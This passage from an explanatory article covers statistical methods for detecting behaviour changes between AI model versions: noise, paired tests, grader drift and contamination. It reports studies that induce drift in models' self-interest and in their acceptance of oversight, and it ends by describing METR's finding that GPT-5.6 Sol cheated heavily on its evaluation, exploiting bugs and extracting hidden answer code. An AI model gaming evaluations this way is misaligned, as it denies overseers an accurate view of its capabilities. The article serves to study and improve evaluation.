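The fall in errors does not account for the whole gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut errors to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4, because the extra memory let agents solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing large data-analysis packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under the strict limit the installation runs out of memory before the model has started on the problem. A model that writes the mathematics itself can still succeed under that limit.

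Comparing two versions therefore requires giving both the same computer, but that may not be enough. If version B has picked up a habit of installing large packages, the habit will lower its score only when the memory limit is tight. The evaluator might then report a real change in behavior as a loss of coding ability.

The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, as expected for tasks that need less memory. Segato also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the API is slower when it is busy, but did not measure this formally. He advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. The 3-point threshold is a rule of thumb from one company's models, but the reasoning applies to any agent that can run out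 of memory or time.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used his method to set the resources for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores, including a uniform time limit of eight hours. They now treat any change in an agent's resources as a reason to rerun the models, because scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

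### An instrument with a stated precision

Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) is the most thorough attempt to apply all this to changes in a model's character. Kaplan wanted a behavioral test that, like a laboratory scale, states the smallest difference it can detect. He first measured the noise, then changed two open models by known amounts to see whether the test would detect the changes.

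The test has three sets of prompts. The self-interest set checks whether the model declines chances to gain resources or influence that its task does not require. The oversight set checks whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets has 30 questions, each worded six ways, for a total of 180 prompts per set. The third set has 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse, each worded only one way. A separate language model labels every reply as aligned or not.

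Asking a question in six paraphrases makes a test less dependent on one wording, but the six replies are not independent. A model that gives a self-interested answer to one paraphrase is likely to do so for the others. In Kaplan's data, this correlation made the variance of some comparisons three times as large as it would have been with independent replies. He therefore calculated his margins of error by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

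For the null test, all 40 configurations answered every self-interest prompt twice. Two samples from the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points, but in both directions, so the average difference was 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. When the grader scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. In the main comparisons, the grader accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%, and real differences between questions for the rest. As in the invented example, adding more questions would have improved the test much more than using a better grader.

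Kaplan used the noise to calculate the smallest shift that the test would detect four times in five, which is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, its answers varied more, and the smallest detectable shift rose to between 6.5 and 8 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, it was 8 to 11 points. On the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so the test could easily have missed a real change in refusals. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

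The same rule applies to the invented refusal test. With 500 questions and one reply each, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 1.77, or about 5 points. To detect the 3-point difference described as important in the claim, the evaluator needs about 1,360 questions, or four replies to each of the original 500.

Kaplan then deliberately changed the models by fine-tuning copies of each on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The comparison model was again a placebo, a copy trained the same way but only on correct advice. Compared with the original models, training on correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen without reasoning. Those comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that a fall in refusals should not be taken as evidence that someone changed the safety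 training.

The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, relative to the copy with only correct advice. Kaplan did not train Llama at the two lower doses.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
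| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights produced behavior that shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. The gap also appeared on medical questions that were not in the training data. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the model gave harmful advice on 2% of these questions with reasoning and 42% without. Measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily with the harmful share, but training on correct advice changed them too, so they could not alone show that a change was harmful.

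At the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off midway, reduced the measured shift from 21 points to 5. Less than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model did not appear to be concealing bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it responds directly. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. Part of the reduction is probably a ceiling effect, because nearly all answers were aligned when reasoning was on, which left little room for differences to show.

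If a provider shortens the default thinking time, users could see new behavior even though the weights have not changed. The causes would be both the new setting and a tendency that entered the weights months earlier. Where the provider allows it, an evaluator should test both versions with reasoning on and off.

An average over many traits can hide a shift too. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven traits at once. The fully harmful copy's overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18. He therefore chose self-interest for the main study, and wrote new questions so that chance effects in the first result would not carry over.

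Here too, the unmodified Qwen model varied by up to 3 points between servers, about as much as the smallest shift the test could detect. The comparisons with reasoning turned on used different servers, so small differences in that column are not evidence of a real change. The jump at 90% harmful data is too large for server variation to explain, and the copies trained on 95% and 99% shifted by similar amounts.

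It is unclear how far the results apply to commercial models. Kaplan tested only two small, open models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and no provider updates. He induced the drift deliberately with a concentrated dose of bad advice, whereas a provider's update mixes many changes, most of them meant to improve the model. It is also unknown whether reasoning hides a shift as thoroughly in a much larger model.

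## Testing whether the difference is larger than noise

After measuring how much version A varies on its own, the evaluator can compare it with version B. In the invented example, A refused 60 of the 500 requests (12%) and B refused 90 (18%), a rise of 6 percentage points. To judge whether noise could explain the rise, the evaluator divides it by its standard error to get $z$. If the versions did not differ, $z$ would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time, and by convention a result outside that range is called *statistically significant*. The *p-value* is the probability that noise alone would produce a difference at least as large as the measured one. People often misread it as the probability that nothing changed, but that probability also depends on how plausible a change was beforehand.

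Choosing the standard error is the hard part. The same 1,000 replies give a $z$ of 2.7, 3.6 or 1.9, depending on what the evaluator assumes about them.

### Comparing request by request

Someone who has only the two refusal rates can treat them as independent samples:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{500} + \frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{500}} \approx 2.25 \text{ points}$$

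That makes $z$ about 2.7 and the 95% interval (the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) 1.6 to 10.4 points. The formula assumes that the requests are independent and that A and B received unrelated sets of them. The second assumption is false here because both versions answered the same 500 requests. B is likely to refuse whatever A refuses, so an unusually alarming batch raises both refusal rates, and most of that increase cancels out of the difference.

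A *paired comparison* takes this into account by looking at what each version did with each request:

| | B answered | B refused |
|---|---|---|
| A answered | 390 | 50 |
| A refused | 20 | 40 |

The 430 requests on which the versions agree contribute nothing to the rise. It consists entirely of the 50 newly refused requests ($b$) minus the 20 newly answered ones ($c$), and its standard error is

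$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{68.2}}{500} \approx 1.65 \text{ points}$$

This is a little less than the 1.77 points that the null test had led the evaluator to expect. The interval narrows to 2.8 to 9.2 points. To test whether there was any change at all, the statistician McNemar proposed a simpler calculation in 1947. If nothing changed, each of the 70 requests that switched was as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, so

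$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{70}} \approx 3.6$$

with a p-value of about 0.0003. When few requests switch, it is better to compute the coin-toss probability exactly. McNemar's test still assumes that the requests are independent of one another.

In the null test, 68 requests changed outcome between two runs of version A, almost as many as the 70 that changed in this comparison. The 68 split 36 to 32, but the 70 split 50 to 20. That uneven split is the evidence of a real difference, and the number of changes alone is weak evidence. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 25,282 benchmark questions. A plain rerun changed 1.3% of the scores from right to wrong or back, and moving the model to other hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8%. Two ways of running it with eight-bit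 numbers, which saves memory, each changed about 9%. With one of them, the changes canceled out and accuracy stayed the same. With the other, accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.00002. A rule that flags any model with more than 5% changed scores would not have distinguished the two, because it would have flagged both. Nor would a rule that ignores accuracy losses below 2 points, because it would have passed both.

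Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test, which checks only for a decline and so halves the p-value. This is fair only if the evaluator decided to look for a decline before seeing the results.

Statisticians used pairing long before it was applied to language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for doing so and a hypothetical example of what goes wrong without them. One model trails another by 3.1 points on a coding test and by 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test, but leads by 2.5 on a third test. Only the lead is statistically significant, because the third test has 5,000 questions, while the coding test has 164. Counting wins and losses alone would make the first model seem weaker.

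Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much pairing improves precision on that coding test, HumanEval. For a model that solves about half the problems, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance, a paired comparison needs 8, and a paired comparison that also averages many replies per problem needs 2 to 4. Averaging helps this much because most of the noise left after pairing usually comes from variation among a model's replies to the same question.

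After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the total scores. With one reply per question, the paired standard error is roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the same as for a single model's score. In the running example, this gives 1.5 to 1.7 points, close to the true 1.65. The estimate can be much too large for nearly identical systems. For the plain rerun of Llama, it is 0.31 points, but the true figure was 0.07.

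### Requests that resemble one another

Suppose the 500 requests are 50 templates, each paraphrased ten ways. Replies to paraphrases of the same template tend to agree, so in McNemar's test one change in behavior can count as up to ten separate pieces of evidence.

Let $m$ be the number of paraphrases per template and $\rho$ the correlation between the paired differences within a template. The variance then grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

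$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error becomes $1.65 \times \sqrt{3.7}$, or about 3.2 points, and the 500 requests are worth about 135 independent ones. The result is no longer significant:

| Analysis of the same replies | Standard error, in points | $z$ | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.25 | 2.7 | 1.6 to 10.4 |
| Paired | 1.65 | 3.6 | 2.8 to 9.2 |
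| Paired, allowing for templates | 3.2 | 1.9 | −0.2 to 12.2 |

The design effect assumes templates of equal size with the same correlation in each. Miller gives a formula that needs neither assumption:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{i \in c} (d_{ic} - \bar d)\right)^2}$$

Here $d_{ic}$ is 1 if version B newly refuses request $i$ of template $c$, −1 if it newly answers it, and 0 if nothing changed, and $\bar d$ is the average of these values. The templates still have to be independent, and there should be at least a few dozen of them. When every template has the same number of requests, the evaluator can get the same answer by averaging the ten differences in each template and treating the 50 averages as the data.

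The correction can be large. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in several languages, and added only 10% on another reading test.

The right row of the table depends on the claim. For a claim about these 500 requests alone, the only relevant noise is the randomness of the replies and the grader, which is about 1.65 points in the null test, so version B almost certainly refuses more of them. For a claim about dangerous-sounding questions in general, the last row applies. NIST likewise found that the usual standard error is too large for claims about a fixed set of questions but valid for claims about the larger set they represent. A statistical model that estimates how hard each question is can reduce the standard error for the larger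 set, but it requires more assumptions.

Even the middle row doesn't quite support the evaluator's written claim of a rise of at least 3 points, because its interval starts at 2.8.

Published evaluations often leave out other sources of error besides clustering. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also accounted for the choice of prompt wording and grader. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In the safety data, differences between three grader models made up 44% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular replies made up another 17%. Adding questions does not reduce the variance from the choice of grader, so as the test grows, the usual confidence interval narrows around a figure that may be wrong and misses the true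 value more often.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a comparison of two versions. If the same grader scores both, its general strictness cancels out, leaving only any tendency to score one version's style of reply differently from the other's.

### What a small test misses

A significant result requires a measured difference of 1.96 standard errors. Noise will push the measurement below the true difference half the time, so to clear the bar four times in five, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That is where the figure of 2.8 standard errors for the smallest detectable change comes from. Turned around, and in the notation used earlier for the sources of noise, it gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference $\delta$ with $k$ replies per question:

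$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\sigma_d^2 + 2\sigma_s^2/k\right)}{\delta^2}$$

If $\sigma_s^2$ includes the grader's noise, this gives 1,360 independent questions needed to detect a 3-point rise. With ten paraphrases per template and the same correlation as above, the design effect raises this number to about 5,000. The evaluator's 500 requests can reliably detect only rises of about 9 points or more.

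Significant results from an underpowered test also exaggerate the true difference. With a standard error of 3.2 points, a measured difference must exceed about 6.2 points to be significant. If the true rise were 3 points, the test would reach significance about one time in six, and almost all of those results would show a rise more than double the real one.

The more common mistake is to read "no significant change" as "no change." Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares a Qwen model with a copy trained on correct medical advice. With reasoning switched on, the original refused 87% of 35 harmful requests and the copy refused 79%. That drop is within the noise for such a small test, but the training may still have weakened refusals, since other researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can do so.

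To show that two versions behave alike, an evaluator needs an *equivalence test*. The evaluator first sets a margin, before seeing the results, within which a difference would not matter. The evaluator can claim equivalence if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside that margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure tests each end separately at the 5% level.) Suppose a later version C refuses 95 of the 500 requests where B refused 90, and the standard error is again 1.65 points. The difference is 1 point, with a 90% interval from −1.7 to 3.7. This difference is not significant, but the interval extends past a margin of 3 points, so with that margin the evaluator cannot claim equivalence either. Two identical versions would pass this test four times in five only if the standard error were about 1 point, which would take more than twice as many requests.

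A difference can also be statistically significant but negligible. When Kübler and colleagues ran a larger Llama model with part of its working memory stored as eight-bit numbers, accuracy fell by 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.14. The fall is significant, but its 90% interval, 0.06 to 0.52 points, is well within a margin of 1 point.

### Testing many behaviors, or the same one every day

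Suppose the evaluator measures 40 behaviors, from refusals to the use of tables, and none of them has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$$

and the expected number is two. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 40 then needs a p-value below 0.00125, or a $z$ beyond 3.2. The paired result in the running example would survive this, if the requests were independent, but the unpaired one would not. The correction works even when the tests are related, but it costs power, raising the smallest detectable change from 2.8 to about 4.1 standard errors.

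The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.00125, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. This keeps the false discovery rate to at most 5%, which suits a broad search whose findings the evaluator will test again on new prompts.

Both methods require knowing how many tests people ran, including those they never reported. Nobody knows this number for claims on social media, where thousands of users informally compare versions and mainly those who notice a difference post about it. The only remedy then is to test the claim on new data.

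Testing one behavior repeatedly causes the same problem. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a public tracker that runs Claude Code on a set of software tasks every day to detect degradation. If a tracker like this tested each day's score against a well-measured baseline at the 5% level, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Pooling the days only partly solves this. An analyst who tests the running total after each new batch has about a 19% chance of a false alarm within ten tests, and a false alarm becomes nearly certain with enough tests.

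Some statistical methods remain valid however many times the evaluator checks the results. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, updated after each question, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses *e-values*, which work like the winnings in a fair bet.

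In the running example, the evaluator might start with a stake of 1 and go through the requests in order, multiplying the stake by 1.4 for each newly refused request and by 0.6 for each newly answered one. If nothing has changed, the two are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting stake, however long it runs. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every request and declare a change once it reaches 20. The 50 newly refused and 20 newly answered requests bring it to $1.4^{50} \times 0.6^{20}$, or about 740. The 36 newly refused and 32 newly answered requests in the null test reduce it to about 0.01. The evaluator has to fix the multipliers beforehand, and the requests must again be independent.

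A long period without change shrinks the stake so much that a later change takes a long time to detect. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of deployed models as *change-point detection*, in which a rule determines after each new observation whether to raise an alarm. Such methods can in effect start a new bet at every step. They usually limit the long-run rate of false alarms, because a monitor that runs indefinitely will eventually raise one.

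### Lucky baselines and misleading averages

If a daily tracker's baseline score was lucky, every later day will look like a decline. Suppose ten models can each solve 60% of a certain kind of task, and each is tested on 50 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 7 points. The highest of the ten scores will typically be about 11 points above that model's true level, and people will write about that model. On a second test, its score will fall by about 11 points on average, even though the model hasn't changed. This is *regression to the mean*, and a high launch score is an obvious candidate for it.

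The same thing happens to effects that researchers pick because they were large. The 18-point shift that led Kaplan to study self-interest shrank to 12 points on new questions. The two estimates do not conflict, because the first was imprecise, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points. An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring the baseline again before the comparison and leaving out the run that first attracted attention. If the old version is no longer available, the average of all its early runs is a better baseline than the best run.

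An average can mislead even when the difference is not due to chance. Suppose 200 of the 500 requests concern drugs and chemicals. Of these, version B newly refuses 44 and newly answers 2. Of the other 300, it newly refuses 6 and newly answers 18. The totals are still 50 new refusals and 20 new answers, and the overall refusal rate still rises by 6 points, but the rate rises by 21 points on drugs and chemicals and falls by 4 on everything else. "B is more cautious" would describe this change poorly. If the rise and the fall had involved the same number of requests, the overall rate would not have changed at all.

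The evaluator should choose the subgroups before looking at the results, because searching through many subgroups brings back the problem of multiple tests. Kübler and colleagues compare several ways to combine separate benchmarks. Pooling all the questions works best when a change affects every benchmark. When a change affects only one, it is better to find the largest drop relative to its benchmark's noise and calculate how often chance would produce a drop at least that large on any of the benchmarks. For one compressed version of Llama, the pooled test found no significant change (a p-value of 0.21), while the largest-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. That may be a real loss on one benchmark, but the researchers tested 17 configurations. If none of them had changed, at least one p-value that low would still appear about a fifth of the time.

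### The winter break and BridgeBench

In December 2023, when many users were complaining that ChatGPT had become lazy, a theory spread that GPT-4 had learned from human writing to slow down at the end of the year. In a post that Willison quotes, Rob Lynch describes testing this by giving gpt-4-turbo the same programming task through the API 477 times with a May date in the system prompt and 477 times with a December date. The average response length was 4,298 with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, about 5% less, with a p-value below 0.0000003.

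DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that the Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo called Lynch's t-test invalid because the reply lengths do not follow a normal distribution, and that he found no significant difference with a more suitable test. His objection to the t-test is weaker than it sounds because a t-test compares averages, and as Miller points out, averages of many values are approximately normally distributed even if the values themselves are not. With 477 replies on each side, this should hold well enough.

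Arawjo's result is not conclusive either. Lynch's figures imply that the lengths varied by about 630 around their average, so a repeat would need about 140 replies per month to detect the same difference four times in five. A smaller repeat could easily miss it. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reports that someone else did reproduce Lynch's result.

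The bigger weakness in the design is that Lynch sampled many replies but used only one task and two dates. The tiny p-value shows that, in this sample, the two system prompts led to different average lengths on that task. It doesn't show that replies would also be shorter on other tasks, or that the season was the reason. Any small edit to a system prompt might change the length by a few percent, and May and June might differ just as much. A proper test would use dozens of tasks and all twelve months, treat each task as a cluster, and check whether the winter months stand out from the others. It would also have to measure laziness more directly, since a shorter program can still be complete.

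Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) came closer to this in *The Date You Didn't Set*, which tested six open models on four benchmarks. They changed only the date in the system prompt, using dates from 2024 to 2026, and set the models to give identical replies whenever the date was the same. Between two such dates, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but most of the switches canceled out, so accuracy changed by only 2.3 points. After a Bonferroni correction for the 24 model-benchmark combinations, none of the accuracy losses at these dates was significant. One small Llama model's output did shift five times as much with January dates as with a typical date. So a date can change what a model writes, which makes Lynch's result believable, but these experiments give no reason to think that models work less hard in winter.

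The BridgeBench claim fails at a more basic step. In April 2026 the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed," meaning secretly weakened. As Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reports, its accuracy on BridgeMind's hallucination test had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier score came from 6 tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks that both runs included, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single fabricated answer, and nobody had repeated the runs. (It is unclear why the earlier score on those tasks is 87.6% and not 83.3%. The two may be different metrics.)

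The second run's scores are evidence that the new tasks were harder. If the 85.4% and the 68.3% use the same metric and every task counts equally, the model scored about 64% on the 24 added tasks, 21 points lower than on the original six in the same run. Harder tasks alone could therefore explain the whole drop. A high rank based on six tasks also tends to fall on a retest.

None of this shows that Opus 4.6 was unchanged. By Wang's rule of thumb, a six-task test with one run on each side can reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more, so a 15-point decline could have gone unnoticed on the shared tasks. To detect a decline that small, BridgeMind would have needed about 65 tasks common to both runs.

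## Checking whether the test changed rather than the model

A statistically significant difference can come from the test rather than the model. Suppose version B had answered all 500 requests exactly as version A did, but a stricter grader had counted B's half-answers as refusals. The measured refusal rate could have risen from 12% to 18%, with an equally small p-value. The prime-number test had the same flaw in both runs, but a test can also change between runs, or stay the same and affect the two versions differently.

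### When the grader is updated

When the grader is a language model, switching to a new version can change scores a lot. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had two versions of Claude Opus review the same 183 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, using the same prompt. Opus 4.6 favored accepting 62% of them and Opus 5.5 only 10%. All 95 papers whose verdicts changed went from accept to reject. Noise can't explain this, because rerunning each version on about two dozen papers changed only one verdict.

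Telling the grader how strict to be did not help. When the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the gap on the smaller set was 79 points. Guo also removed the scores from the written critiques and had each version rate the other's. The newer version's critiques lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points on average, even though the newer version was the more lenient rater when it saw only the critiques. Much of the change therefore came from what the newer version wrote about the papers, and an instruction about leniency is unlikely to undo that.

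Newer graders are not always stricter. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had successive models grade the same 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000:

| Old grader | New grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
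| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Newer graders are also not always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight graders, including four successive MiniMax releases. According to the summary of its results in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the only robust gain in accuracy was between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up.

An evaluator who has saved version A's replies can measure the effect of a new grader by having it score them again. If $R(v, g)$ is the refusal rate that grader $g$ finds in version $v$'s replies, the reported difference splits into two parts:

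$$R(B, \text{new}) - R(A, \text{old}) = \left[R(B, \text{new}) - R(A, \text{new})\right] + \left[R(A, \text{new}) - R(A, \text{old})\right]$$

Suppose the new grader finds 16% refusals in the same replies that the old one scored at 12%. The change in grader then accounts for 4 of the 6 points, and the change in replies accounts for the other 2. Rescoring the replies takes 500 calls to the grader and none to version A, so it works even after the provider has retired version A. In the invented null test, an unchanged grader scored the same 500 replies twice and changed 8 labels. If a new grader changes about that many, it is probably no different on this test, but a rise from 12% to 16% requires at least 20 changed labels.

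If the old grader is still available, it should score version B's replies too. If the gap between A and B is 2 points under the new grader but 5 under the old one, the graders score something in B's style differently. Someone then has to read the replies that received different scores.

Re-scoring shows that two graders differ, but to tell which one is right, the evaluator needs an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of replies that people have already labeled. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixes anchors into the stream of new replies and tracks the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels. The anchors never change, so changes to the model under test can't affect the gap, and a shift larger than noise means the grader has changed.

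Li runs one sequential test on the new replies and another on the anchors. A stricter grader can set off the alarm on the new replies first, so the method waits for a set number of further items, called the window, before it attributes the change to the model. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method identified a grader change in all 60 runs. When Li gave the grader a stricter prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs with a window of 300 items. If both alarms go off within the window, the method attributes the change to the grader even if the model has also become worse, so the evaluator has to compare the versions again under one grader.

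The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. In Sunkavalli's data, individual essays' score changes varied around the average change by 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of graders. At that level of variation, 20 anchor essays are enough to reliably detect an average shift of about 30 to 65 points. Twenty were enough to detect four of the five shifts in the study, but detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100. Correcting each grader with 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, though any one correction was typically off by about 7 points. One grader became unavailable partway through the study, so it is wise to score the anchors while the old grader still works.

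Correcting the average is not always enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested three pairs of graders on research proposals, and each pair differed in its own way:

- The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation on both weak and strong proposals. A correction could repair most of the average shift, but not the changes in individual scores.
- The newer Gemma was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. These changes largely canceled out in the average.
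- The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a specific justification for each one.

The paper proposes an audit of about 200 grader calls on anchors. If more than half the scores are identical, the new grader is unusable for that test. If its ranking of the anchors differs from the old grader's by more than rankings differ between reruns of the same grader, the evaluator should re-score everything or keep the old grader. Adjusting the scores is reasonable only if neither problem occurs. The exact cutoffs are provisional because the researchers chose them after seeing some of their data.

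### Revised questions and rerun baselines

Replacing a few questions can also change a score. If the maintainers of the refusal test swap 50 of its 500 requests for more alarming ones, and an unchanged model refuses 60% of the new requests, compared with 12% of the ones they replaced, the model's overall refusal rate rises by 4.8 percentage points (10% of 48). The evaluator can check for this by recalculating both scores on the 450 requests that stayed the same.

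Developers' own reports carry the same risk. A *system card*, a developer's report on a model's safety and capability tests, usually lists older models for comparison. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. Policies, graders and datasets also change over time, so OpenAI says that scores from outside the card's comparison table are generally not comparable. In this card, OpenAI also merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests and renamed its "violence" test "gore."

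GPT-5.5's score on its own launch card and GPT-5.6's score on the new card may come from different snapshots, questions and graders. Taking both scores from the new card is safer, though the GPT-5.5 tested there may differ slightly from the model people used at launch. A card can also change after publication. In August 2026, OpenAI added results from an updated set of tests with less ambiguous grading to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

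A scoring rule can even reverse the direction of a change. On HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.6 before adjustment. Longer replies have more chances to meet the grading criteria, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate below it. GPT-5.5's replies averaged 2,313 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,764. The adjusted scores were 56.5 and 57.0, so a 2.8-point drop became a slight rise. It is valid to compare the two raw scores or the two adjusted scores, but not one model's raw score with the other's adjusted score.

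### Questions the newer model has seen

A newer version has usually trained on more recent text, which may include the test's questions and answers. This *contamination* can raise a score without any gain in ability. Guo gave models only the titles of 60 papers whose acceptance decisions were already public. Opus 4.6 recognized one, while Opus 5.5 recognized 28 and correctly named the first author in all 27 cases where it offered a name. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* found that the newer Qwen recognized 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the older one.

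A model's claim to recognize something is weak evidence that it does. In its reviews, Opus 4.6 claimed to recognize 19 papers that first appeared online months after its release. A better check is to ask for details that can be verified, such as the first author, and to mix in invented titles. Opus 5.5 did not claim to recognize any of the 20 titles Guo invented.

Recognition also doesn't show how much the score changed, but it allows a rough upper limit. If the newer version has seen an extra share $c$ of the questions, and the older version scored $p$ overall, then memorized answers can add at most

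$$c\,(1-p)$$

provided the seen questions are about as hard as the rest. With an extra 17% of the questions seen and an old score of 60%, the limit is 6.8 points. A larger gain needs another explanation, at least in part.

The evaluator can measure the effect directly by writing new questions of the same kind and testing both versions on them. Suppose B beats A by 8 points on the published questions and by 2 on the new ones. The other 6 points are specific to the published questions, most likely because of contamination. The evaluator has to test A on the new questions too, because B's score could also drop if they are harder. The same check works for refusals, because training on a public set of harmless but alarming requests could improve the score on that set without making the model less cautious elsewhere. Guo avoided the problem by using papers still under review, whose decisions no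 model could have memorized.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, could not settle on a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. OpenAI had given METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and it received a guide to setting up the Codex harness and answers to a risk questionnaire. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

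METR was trying to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested on the same harness, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

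| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

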